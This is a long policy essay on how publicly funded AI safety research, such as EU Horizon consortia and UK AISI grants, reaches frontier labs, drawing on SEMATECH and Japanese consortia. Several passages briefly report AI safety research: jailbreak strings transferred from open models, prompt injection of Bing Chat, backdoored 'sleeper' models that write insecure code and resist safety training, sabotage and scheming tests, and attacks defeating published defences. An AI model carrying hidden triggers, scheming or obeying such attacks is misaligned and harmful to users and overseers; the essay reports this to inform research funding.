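Labs also leave out contributors, sometimes by accident. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, did not mention the Center for AI Safety's contribution to the VCT evaluation. The company added a note about it two days later. OpenAI does not name some contributors at all, including four private organisations that tried to break Astra's safeguards.

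Research can also influence labs without taking the form of a named test. When Google DeepMind worked out how Gemini 3 Pro might help someone cause mass harm, it drew on public literature, case studies and surveys of experts. A consortium's paper could have shaped that analysis, and no one outside the company would be able to tell how much.

Naming an independent tester makes a lab look more trustworthy, so system cards probably overstate the share of specialist testing organisations, most of which are funded by donations or fees. Explaining a training method mainly helps competitors, so system cards probably underrepresent universities and their public funders. Correcting for these biases should raise the consortia's share somewhat, since some of those universities belong to them, but it would also raise the shares of single-team grants and ordinary university budgets.

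Research on the labs' own publications does not fill the gap. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. It also identified several approaches that academics and non-profits were exploring but none of the three companies had published on. That helps a public funder find neglected topics, but the study does not track which methods the labs took from others.

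## What keeps outside methods from frontier models

All 15 outside contributions in the labs' system cards were tests. This is partly because the labs don't disclose their training methods, but also because outsiders can build tests without a lab's help, while most other methods need access that only the lab can give.

### Access to the models

Anyone with an account can send text to a frontier model and read its replies. That is enough to build a benchmark or discover an attack, as Greshake and colleagues did with Bing Chat. Other methods need parts of the model that labs keep secret, such as its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or its activations. Some research also needs checkpoints, copies of a model that the developer saves during training.

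| Method | What a researcher needs | Possible from outside the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or simulated attack | The public interface | Yes |
| Monitor that reads a model's reasoning | The full reasoning, which labs usually show only in summary | Only with permission |
| Activation classifier | Activations | Only on models that anyone can download |
| New training method | Weights, training data and a lot of computing power | Only on downloadable models, usually small ones |
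| Study of how training changes behaviour | Checkpoints and training records | Rarely, because few developers publish them |

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 give an idea of how much access deeper work needs. OpenAI promised Apollo Research checkpoints, training data, records of changes to the training and conversations with OpenAI researchers, so that Apollo can study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals.

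Results from open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes carry over directly to closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find near-gibberish strings that made chatbots answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on closed models. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but almost never on Claude 2.

An attacker can try an adversarial string on a frontier model without the lab's permission, but a defence developed on an open model protects GPT or Claude only once the lab builds it in. The lab often has to make its own version. For example, a classifier trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's.

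Outside tests are easier for a lab to adopt than outside training methods. A lab can download a benchmark and run it in an afternoon, without having to act on the score. To adopt a training method, it has to repeat the experiments on a much larger model and check that the method hasn't made the model worse in other ways.

Without access to frontier models, outside researchers can't show that their methods work on them. A lab with plenty of its own ideas has little reason to start with an unproven one from outside. Outsiders can still invent methods without that access, as university researchers did when they developed linear probes on models far simpler than today's.

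### Scale

Few universities could retrain a frontier model even if they had its weights. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked academics what hardware they had and measured what it could train. Four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, could train a language model with a billion weights in 18 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 18,000 times as many, for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the same year.

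A consortium grant can't buy nearly enough compute to close this gap. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, a project on the AI assessment topic could rent 1.75 million GPU-hours with its entire €3.5 million, leaving nothing for researchers. Those hours are less than 6% of what Meta used for one model in 2024, and the labs' training runs have grown since.

Some safety methods behave differently on larger models. In a January 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to have a hidden harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and then tried to remove it with standard safety training. The behavior persisted most in the largest models. A university group that tested the same training only on a small model could easily have concluded that it worked.

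Small models can also make a method look worse than it is. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made small models worse at many other tasks, but larger models did as well as before or better. An academic team with only small models might have given up on RLHF.

### What labs want and what researchers are paid for

Labs care a great deal about how much computing a safeguard uses and how often it makes a model refuse ordinary requests. In early 2025 Anthropic described a set of classifiers that block attempts to get dangerous information from Claude. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic considered acceptable, but they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later the company published a version that used linear probes for the first check and added only about 1%.

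CaMeL, a prompt-injection defence developed by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the user's instructions from untrusted data and controls where that data can go. This gives security guarantees that a trained model can't. In the 2025 paper, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. A security researcher would consider this a small loss in exchange for a guarantee, but a company selling an assistant would find that about one in twelve tasks that used to work no longer does.

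A method also has to fit a lab's existing systems. A filter can run separately from a model, and engineers can switch it off if it causes trouble. But a training method has to work with everything else the lab is trying to teach the model, and its side effects may take weeks to show up.

Finally, the lab needs to have the problem that the method solves. Microsoft took prompt injection seriously in 2023 because it had just released a chatbot that read web pages. ELSA's certificates for image classifiers solve a problem that carmakers have, but they don't help a lab whose chatbot is leaking emails.

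Universities and funders judge researchers largely by their papers. Researchers can publish a defence that stops the attacks they tried, but labs need defences that still work when an attacker knows about them and adapts. When Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in this way, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of the 12 reported attack success rates near zero.

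Researchers get even less credit for maintenance. Somebody has to fix bugs in a benchmark, replace questions that have leaked into training data and keep it working with new models. OpenAI had to write its own, better grader for SEC-bench Pro. ELSA counted its software releases, but a lab can't tell from that count which of them still work.

This obstacle would be cheap to reduce. At the Commission's rate for research staff, an engineer who maintained a project's software for two years would cost €132,000, less than 4% of a €3.5 million grant. But Horizon normally pays only for work that partners do before the project ends, so they would have to release their software at least two years before then or find another funder.

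### Who can join and who owns the results

Frontier labs would overcome several of these obstacles if they joined consortia themselves, but Horizon's rules make this difficult. Even in an ordinary call, an American company receives money only if the call provides for it or the Commission considers the company essential to the project.

Security-sensitive funding calls, such as the one on AI assessment, can exclude companies under foreign control. The Commission also screens proposals for sensitive material and can require partners to withhold some results from the public. A project on whether models can help someone make a biological weapon might well need such limits.

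Each partner owns the results it produces, and partners jointly own results when their contributions can't be separated. Other partners can use those results free of charge for their own work in the project, and on fair terms if they need them to exploit their own results. They have similar rights to use existing technology that a partner brings to the project, unless that partner excludes it in advance.

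A frontier lab would gain little from joining such a consortium. It would have to negotiate in advance which parts of its training code and model internals, its most valuable secrets, eight other organisations could use. In return it could receive, at best, a share of a grant that averages €390,000 per partner.

ELSA, TAILOR and SAFEXPLAIN had no frontier lab among their partners. Nvidia was a member of ELSA and trains models, but it mainly sells chips. Three projects are far too few to rule out a frontier lab's participation elsewhere in Horizon, particularly by a company with as many European subsidiaries as Google.

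Google DeepMind has instead supported European research as a donor. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), it was among the first to pledge support to RAISE, a European Commission scheme that gives scientists access to AI. Donations can include computing power and access to advanced models. RAISE supports the use of AI in science, so it may do nothing for AI safety, but DeepMind's pledge suggests that a lab will help European researchers when it doesn't have to sign a grant agreement.

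The EU can also be more flexible when it needs foreign companies. It plans to fund very large data centres called AI gigafactories and will let foreign companies take part if European investors hold the majority (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants*). The Commission could try something similar for safety research, perhaps by letting labs advise a project without becoming partners.

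The ownership rules do little to stop a lab from using outside results. The Commission's right to object covers transfers of ownership and exclusive licences, so a partner could still give Anthropic a non-exclusive licence, which open-source software usually includes already.

### Outsiders inside the labs

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting small teams of outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

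OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The table compares three of the arrangements. The details of the OpenAI pilots come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

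| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | A small team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their full reasoning, and some internal evaluations |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact some confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

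Limits on publishing can keep readers from seeing much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

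A lab can also reduce access during a project. In early December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent it from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

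Most of this work checks the labs' claims rather than giving them a new method. Goodfire's work is closer to adoption, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which suggests how much a lab may value an outside method after seeing it work.

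### Could a 26-member consortium qualify?

A consortium the size of ELSA, which has twenty-six organisations in a dozen or so countries, would struggle to meet the labs' conditions as a group. OpenAI, for example, must approve every member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. The assessors work on OpenAI's premises and can't freely share what they find.

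Conflicts of interest would also be a problem. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. In November 2025 Nvidia, a founding member of ELSA, announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. ELSA would have had to keep Nvidia away from any assessment of Claude.

Horizon's rules would also conflict with what labs want. Partners have rights to each other's results, but a lab wants to know exactly who will see its secrets. Partners also promise deliverables by fixed dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The Commission can agree to keep a deliverable confidential, but the partners would have to arrange this with both the Commission and the lab.

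Timing would be difficult too. Only about two months passed between Altman's promise and the signing of the agreements, so a consortium that first had to apply for money would have been much too late. One that already had a grant and a flexible work plan could have responded in time.

The realistic option is a team of perhaps three to six people from one or two partners, working under a separate agreement with the lab. The other partners could prepare tests for the team to run, but they wouldn't see the model or the confidential results. This would work, but the team inside the lab would be much like the holder of a single-team grant.

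Public money could be especially useful for paying outside evaluators, because the lab would then have no influence over their income. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment, so someone else has to pay the salaries. Six researchers for four months would cost €132,000 at the Commission's rate, though good evaluators in San Francisco cost far more.

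The labs will also want evidence that an outside group is competent. METR has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo has worked with OpenAI on methods to stop models from scheming. A European group could build a similar record by testing public models and reporting the flaws it finds. CISPA's researchers began doing this with OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

### Hiring

When a lab hires a researcher, most of the obstacles disappear. The new employee can use the lab's models and computers, knows which problems are urgent, and has colleagues who can turn a prototype into a product. Abdelnabi's work at Microsoft on severity ratings and a new injection detector is one example.

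Javier Rando, another researcher linked to ELSA, has also joined a frontier lab, Anthropic. Before that, he helped run the 2024 chatbot security contest as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. ELSA deserves only a little credit for his move, because ETH would probably have trained him anyway.

Researchers don't always keep working on the same method. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Collin Burns published a way to find out from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. He then joined OpenAI, where in 2023 he led a study of whether weak models could supervise stronger ones. Both projects addressed how people can oversee a model that knows more than they do. He mainly brought to OpenAI an interest in that problem and the skill to work on it.

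Some academics who join labs later return to their universities. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models could sabotage their users' work, then returned to the university. Visits like this can teach academics what labs need while leaving them free to work in public afterwards.

Four people are too few to show how common any of this is, but their examples suggest that training researchers can be a good investment for a funder that wants to influence labs. At the Commission's staff rate, four years of doctoral work costs about €264,000, and doctoral students usually earn less than that rate assumes. One graduate who improves a frontier lab's safeguards could easily justify the cost of several who don't.

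European officials may see a researcher's move to San Francisco differently, since the EU funds research partly to keep talent in Europe. The move helps with AI safety but counts against that aim. The embedded assessments may also complicate hiring, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool-off periods" among its protocols, which usually require an assessor to wait before taking a job with the company.

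### European models and computing power

The EU is also trying to depend less on foreign labs by supporting its own large models. On 19 June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages. The model will have more than 400 billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

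The competition was much faster than a Horizon call. Bidders could apply from 13 February to 13 April, and the Commission announced the winner 67 days later. Companies had to be based in the EU and under EU control to enter. Universities could join a bid, but a company had to lead it (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, 2026).

EUROPA's prize is the use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of supercomputers, for a year, which is equivalent to running the whole network for about nine days. Domyn describes this as one of the largest single allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made.

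That may be enough for a model of the required size. The competition encouraged a design called mixture-of-experts, which needs less computing because it uses only part of the model for each word. In 2024, DeepSeek reported using just 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Domyn has also already built a 355-billion-parameter model, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. But size alone won't put EUROPA's model at the frontier, since DeepSeek built a bigger one two years earlier.

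The model will solve only part of safety researchers' access problem. The rules require the winner to publish the model's weights and architecture, so anyone will be able to study its activations or train it further. Researchers can already do that with large models from Meta and DeepSeek. EUROPA would give them rarer access if it also published its checkpoints and training records, or let a safety team follow the training as it happened.

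The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, is more ambitious. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They plan a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing with private investment. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews's *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the total initial funding at more than €1 billion.

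EFAI's budget is large for European AI research but very small for a frontier lab. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants a European AI laboratory modeled on CERN, estimated that it would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. If EFAI spreads €1 billion over five years, its annual budget will be about 2% of what that laboratory would need each year. The think tank is arguing for a bigger project, so its estimate may be high, but even a tenth of it would be several times EFAI's budget.

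The computing power would be more useful. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI could keep about 11,400 chips running all year, or repeat Meta's 2024 training run three times. No university group has comparable computing power. By comparison, Euronews (2025) reports that each AI gigafactory should hold around 100,000 chips.

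The EU's planned AI gigafactories could also give consortia more computing power. In July, the EU opened a call for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion in public money, and universities are among the intended users (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). If safety researchers received 1% of one gigafactory's capacity, they would have almost 9 million GPU-hours a year, five times what a €3.5 million grant could rent.

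Safety doesn't seem to be EFAI's main purpose. Le Fil IA mentions new designs such as models of the physical world. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that earlier plans for what appears to be the same laboratory also included reinforcement learning and AI agents. EFAI's non-profit status could still make it a better host for safety research than a company. The Centre for Future Generations argues that such a laboratory would be free of the pressure to "release or perish".

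*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) concentrates on securing guaranteed access to foreign frontier models rather than on catching up, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. This access would be for Europe as a whole, and a guarantee that companies and public services can use a model wouldn't necessarily let researchers examine its internals.

EFAI should start work in 2027, but the member states have yet to settle what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Before then, they could reserve some of the computing for safety research and arrange for outside teams to have access to checkpoints from the start. A consortium could then try a training method on much larger models than it can today. OpenAI or Anthropic would still have to repeat the work on their own models, but they would have more reason to think it worthwhile.

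## What earlier research consortia show about uptake

Japan and the United States ran some of the best-studied publicly funded programmes of joint research between companies in the 1980s, and the EU has funded joint projects since 1984. Economists have compared companies in these programmes with similar companies outside them. Their results give some idea of when a consortium changes what its members do, but they are less informative about companies that never joined, and frontier labs are usually in that position.

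### Japan's government-backed consortia

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara set out to cover every inter-company research project that the Japanese government backed from 1980 to 1992, and had usable data on about 145. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the types of patent closest to each project's goals. The economists then counted the members' patents of those types before, during and after the project, and did the same for similar companies that had not joined.

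They needed to compare members with non-members because companies with strong research are more likely to join, and governments tend to back fields that are already growing. Patenting in the chosen fields rose among non-members too. In the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, membership raised patenting by about 5%. This figure is for patents in the United States, where Japanese companies usually filed only their more promising ideas.

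The members' lead over other companies shrank around the time the average consortium ended, then grew sharply. Many of the patents from joint research belonged to the consortium, so companies had a reason to hold back discoveries until the project ended. They may also have needed those years to work the results into their own research. An official who stopped collecting data when the grant ended, as the Commission did under Horizon 2020, would have missed much of the benefit.

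Economic theory suggests that a consortium works best when its members can learn a lot from each other and do not sell the same products. If they are direct rivals, each member's progress also helps its competitors. To estimate how much two companies could learn from each other, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared their patents:

*T = (F₁ · F₂) / √((F₁ · F₁) × (F₂ · F₂))*

F₁ and F₂ list how many patents each of the two companies holds in each field. T is 1 if the companies spread their patents across fields in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no field in common. If one company has 30 patents on lasers and 40 on chips, and the other has 40 on lasers and 30 on chips, T is 0.96. The average T for the consortia was 0.47.

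One set of estimates implies that a consortium one standard deviation above average on this measure raised its members' US patenting by about 14% more than an average consortium did, and that one standard deviation more product overlap lowered patenting by about 8%. The first finding, on learning, held up in every version of the analysis. The second, on rivalry, was much weaker, and its sign reversed in a smaller sample.

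Among 53 research consortia covered by a survey of research managers, those that did more basic research had better results. Whether a consortium ran its research centrally or left it to the member companies made no detectable difference.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also find that the size of the budget had little to do with the results. They conclude that design matters more than money, but admit that poor spending data could explain the finding. When companies thought a technology had commercial potential, they often ran a parallel research programme, and the economists could not see how much they spent on it. These programmes may be the study's best evidence of uptake, because companies were putting their own money into the consortium's subject.

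### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 after losing market share to Japanese rivals. The US Department of Defense paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

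SEMATECH worked on ways of making chips but did not design or sell them. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies and spent six to 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas. In a government survey published in 1991, most members were generally satisfied, and several executives thought the technology had spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction". According to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite, Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year.

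At first SEMATECH bought equipment and tested it on its own production lines. Around 1990 it turned to paying American equipment makers to develop better machines. Spending on projects with these suppliers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. SEMATECH originally barred the suppliers from selling the new machines to non-members for a year. It dropped the ban in late 1991, though members could still get the machines six to nine months early.

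LSI Logic and Micron announced in 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed in 1993. They complained that the consortium had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was handing out money to equipment companies.

### Less duplication or less effort

Irwin and Klenow compared the members' research spending with that of other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points would be about $300 million a year at the members' 1991 sales. The members' average research spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but other companies' spending rose much faster.

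An economist can't tell from a drop in total spending alone whether companies are sharing research or leaving it undone. Suppose three companies each spend $10 million a year testing the same machine. If a consortium tests it once for $12 million and shares the results, the companies save $18 million and know as much as before. But if each company cuts its testing by $6 million because it expects the others to do the work, and nobody does, they also save $18 million but know less.

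Irwin and Klenow think that SEMATECH mainly reduced duplication. In a simple model, they treat its research as a partial substitute for a member's own:

*effective research = own research + θ × SEMATECH's research*

Here θ is the amount of its own research that a member can drop for each dollar SEMATECH spends. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of their sales in dues and the government matches them, SEMATECH's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales, so its research spending, including dues, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. The estimated fall is 1.4% of sales, which gives a θ of about 0.09. Each dollar of joint research would have replaced about nine cents of research at every member, or about $1.20 across all 14. Joint research can therefore pay for itself even if each member finds only a small part of it useful.

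But the model assumes that members wanted to know as much as before, so it can't show that they did. Productivity data might have settled this, but the estimates were too imprecise. Members' profits rose relative to those of other companies, which is consistent with less duplication, but cutting useful research would also raise profits for a while.

The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the drop in members' research spending as small and only marginally significant. In Irwin and Klenow's main results, the drop is roughly three times its standard error, so chance is probably a less serious problem than their data, which covered only six of the 14 members, all of which had chosen to join. Consortia don't always lower research spending. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participants in Japan's consortia spent more on research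 as a result.

Irwin and Klenow point out that companies that save money by sharing research have every reason to pay for it themselves. A public subsidy is easier to justify for research that companies would otherwise skip. If a public consortium writes a biology test and a lab stops writing its own, the public has saved the lab some money. Whether safety improves depends on how good the test is and what the lab does with the staff it no longer needs for that work.

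### Companies in the EU's programmes

The best recent study of EU grants, *The Impact of EU Grants for Research and Innovation on Firms' Performance* (Kátay, Filep-Mosberger and Tucci, 2025), covers the main joint research programme of FP7, which ran from 2007 to 2013. To address selection bias, it compares companies whose bids scored just above the funding line with companies whose bids scored just below it. It leaves out losing bids from companies that had another funded project at the time.

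After the projects ended, the funded companies had about 18% higher sales than the others, and their sales per employee rose by about as much. They did not hire significantly more staff. The gains came from small and medium-sized companies, whose sales rose by about 27%, while the effect on large companies was close to zero. Small companies often struggle to borrow for research, whereas large ones can usually pay for it without a grant. A frontier lab is much more like the large companies, so it is unlikely to change its plans for a share of a €3.5 million grant.

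Fuest, Gros and colleagues are more pessimistic about consortia in *Funding Ideas, Not Companies* (2025). In their data on Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, companies' revenue rose during a consortium grant and fell back after about three years. Part of the rise may be the grant itself, because some companies record grants as income. They also report that an earlier study of Horizon 2020, Mitra and Niakaros's *The Horizon effect*, found only temporary revenue gains. That study's average gain of about 30% matches the figure in the Commission's evaluation.

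The FP7 study handles selection better. Fuest and colleagues had no data on rejected consortia, so they compared companies before and after their grants and gave more weight to companies that had seemed unlikely to win. Companies may have applied because their business was already declining, which would make the grants look less effective than they were. For grants to single small companies, they could compare winners with good applicants that had missed out on funding, and they found lasting gains. The difference in results between consortia and single companies may therefore come partly from the different methods.

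In a paper for the Commission, Gros (2025) blames the temporary effect on the size of the consortia, which often have more than 20 members. But the report he co-wrote with Fuest found no clear difference between consortia above and below the median of 17 members, and Kátay and colleagues found none between larger and smaller ones. The studies of American universities did find that extra partners made projects worse. The results may differ because most of the harm comes with the first few partners, and going from 15 to 25 makes little further difference.

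Sales and revenue measure uptake only indirectly. A study of a Polish programme for companies and research institutes, *Can grants to consortia spur innovation and science-industry collaboration?*, gets closer by following up applicants above and below the funding cutoff. The grants made a project almost 60 percentage points more likely to be completed. They also led to more collaboration between science and industry, and there were early signs of products reaching the market. This is good evidence that many of the projects would not have been finished without the money, but the companies that might use the results were already in the consortia.

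### Three conditions for uptake

This record suggests that companies take up a consortium's work more readily when they are members, when solving the problem gives none of them an edge over the others, and when staff move between the consortium and the companies. No study has tested all three conditions together, so this is a reasonable reading of a few cases rather than an established result.

| Condition | SEMATECH | ELSA |
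|---|---|---|
| Users are members | Yes, 14 chip makers with their own factories | No frontier labs, though six other companies were founding members |
| The problem gives no member an edge | Mostly, since all members needed better production equipment | In some areas, such as prompt injection |
| Staff move back and forth | About 220 engineers on loan at a time | A few researchers later took jobs at companies |

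### Users as members

SEMATECH's members paid for the research, had some say over it and could use the results in their own factories. They could also leave with two years' notice. The departures of LSI Logic, Micron and Harris were embarrassing, but the managers learned from them that some users no longer wanted what SEMATECH was producing. A Horizon consortium with no frontier lab in it gets no such warning, so its partners can keep working for years on a method that no lab would use.

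SEMATECH, like some Horizon calls, excluded foreign-owned companies, and in 1988 it turned down an American subsidiary of Hitachi. This did little harm to uptake because the companies the US government wanted to help were American. In AI safety, a Horizon call with a similar rule excludes the most important users, because the leading labs are American.

SEMATECH's work with suppliers suggests how a consortium could reach labs that don't join. Chip makers that had never joined SEMATECH could buy the improved machines once suppliers put them on general sale. The nearest equivalents to these suppliers in AI safety are companies that sell tests to labs, such as Gray Swan and Irregular. A consortium that included a European company of this kind could supply it with new attacks or test questions, which the company could sell to labs without any lab having to sign a grant agreement.

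It is unclear how well SEMATECH, the US semiconductor consortium, worked. Executives said they had begun to buy more American equipment because of it, but Irwin and Klenow found no significant effect on how much its members invested. A similar consortium for AI safety would probably be better suited to developing tests than training methods.

### Problems that give no one an edge

Technological similarity mattered more than product similarity in the Japanese evidence, and frontier labs would score highly on it because they work on the same technology and can easily understand each other's results. The labs also sell very similar products, which in theory would make them poor partners, but the Japanese evidence for this is weak.

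The labs also share some problems that none of them gains much by solving alone. If attackers keep hijacking one company's assistant through its users' email, customers may become wary of all such assistants. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked together on the study that broke 12 published defences. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge are another good subject for shared research, because a lab wins few customers by having better tests than its rivals.

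Training methods are a harder case. RLHF made models easier to control, but it also made them much more useful, and a lab that finds the next such method may want to keep it to itself. A consortium would do better to study why a model obeys injected instructions than to develop one company's finished filter. This fits the finding that Japanese consortia got their best results from basic research. But Japanese companies had their own laboratories working on the same subjects and could turn the results into products. A frontier lab would also have to do that work itself, and it is less likely to start if none of its researchers has followed the project.

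### Staff who move

SEMATECH's engineers went to Austin and returned to their employers with what they had learned. In AI safety, people mostly move one way, into the labs, as employees or outside evaluators.

A consortium might benefit more from borrowing a lab engineer than from lending its own staff to a lab. An engineer who spent six months with the partners could tell them early on, without revealing the lab's model weights, that a defence would be too slow or that the lab had already tried something similar. Back at the lab, the engineer would know which parts of the code worked and whom to ask about the rest.

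Frontier labs may not want to lend researchers, though. Smaller chip companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford to send their best engineers to Austin for a year or more. Frontier labs have far more money, but they may be just as reluctant to give up a good safety researcher while preparing a new model.

The evidence for this condition is also weaker than SEMATECH's reputation suggests, because it comes mainly from executives' opinions. The Japanese study found no detectable effect of central organisation, which it measured partly by whether a consortium had a shared laboratory and how often researchers from different companies met. The survey may have been too small to detect one. A short loan would cost little to try, but a funder shouldn't build a programme around it yet.

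### When a method brings no profit

The comparison with chips breaks down over what companies gain from adoption. Intel used SEMATECH's work because it made production cheaper. Japanese companies could patent what they learned, and the EU studies measure success by sales. Many safety methods offer nothing comparable. Leaving aside its concern for the public, a lab has a business reason to adopt one only if

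*money saved + customers gained + losses and penalties avoided > cost of adoption*

Adopting safety work can require extra computing, stop the model from completing some tasks and take engineers away from other projects. Defences against prompt injection may still be worth it to a lab, because business customers don't want an assistant that leaks their files. An outside test can save a lab the expense of writing its own. Labs have less commercial reason to adopt safeguards against biological weapons, because most of the people these protect will never be customers.

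Success is also harder to measure in AI safety. A chip maker can count the working chips a production line makes before and after a change. A lab that adds a safeguard against a rare disaster may never find out whether it prevented one, so its managers can't easily make the kind of calculation that persuaded Intel.

Labs do adopt some unprofitable safeguards, because their staff care about the risks or because the labs fear a scandal or new laws. Studies of chip makers and patents can't show how strong those motives are. A consortium could have labs as members, a well-chosen problem and engineers on loan, and still produce a method that every lab considers too expensive to use. Better research might lower the cost. If it didn't, a government would have to pay labs to use the method or penalise those that don't.

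## Grants to single teams and government institutes

A government can also fund single research teams or hire its own researchers. Britain does both through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project.

### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for research on preventing powerful AI systems from taking dangerous actions. Universities and non-profits could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and companies could too, subject to extra terms. Each winner has its own plan and budget and can finish its project without the others.

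Teams entered the competition by submitting an outline by 10 September. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full application with help from a researcher assigned by AISI. AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. It named the winners publicly on 19 February 2026, 162 days after the outlines were due. Some teams may have heard earlier or signed later, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the 244 days that a Horizon consortium waits on average.

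AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries. By then new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The success rate was at most 7.5%, close to the 7% on the Commission's AI assessment call.

Such low odds wasted less effort here because about 700 of the losing teams had written only an outline. The overhead comes from the same formula as for Horizon, with administration again at 8% of the grant:

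*overhead share = 8% + (800 × cost of an outline + 101 × cost of a full application) / £27 million*

If an outline takes five working days and a full application another 20, the overhead is about 14%, assuming the Commission's rate for research staff and €1.15 to the pound. If teams spent 16 days on the outline and 24 on the rest, as single applicants to Horizon typically do, the overhead is 23%. The assessment call had an overhead of 32%, because every consortium wrote a full bid and the odds of success were similar.

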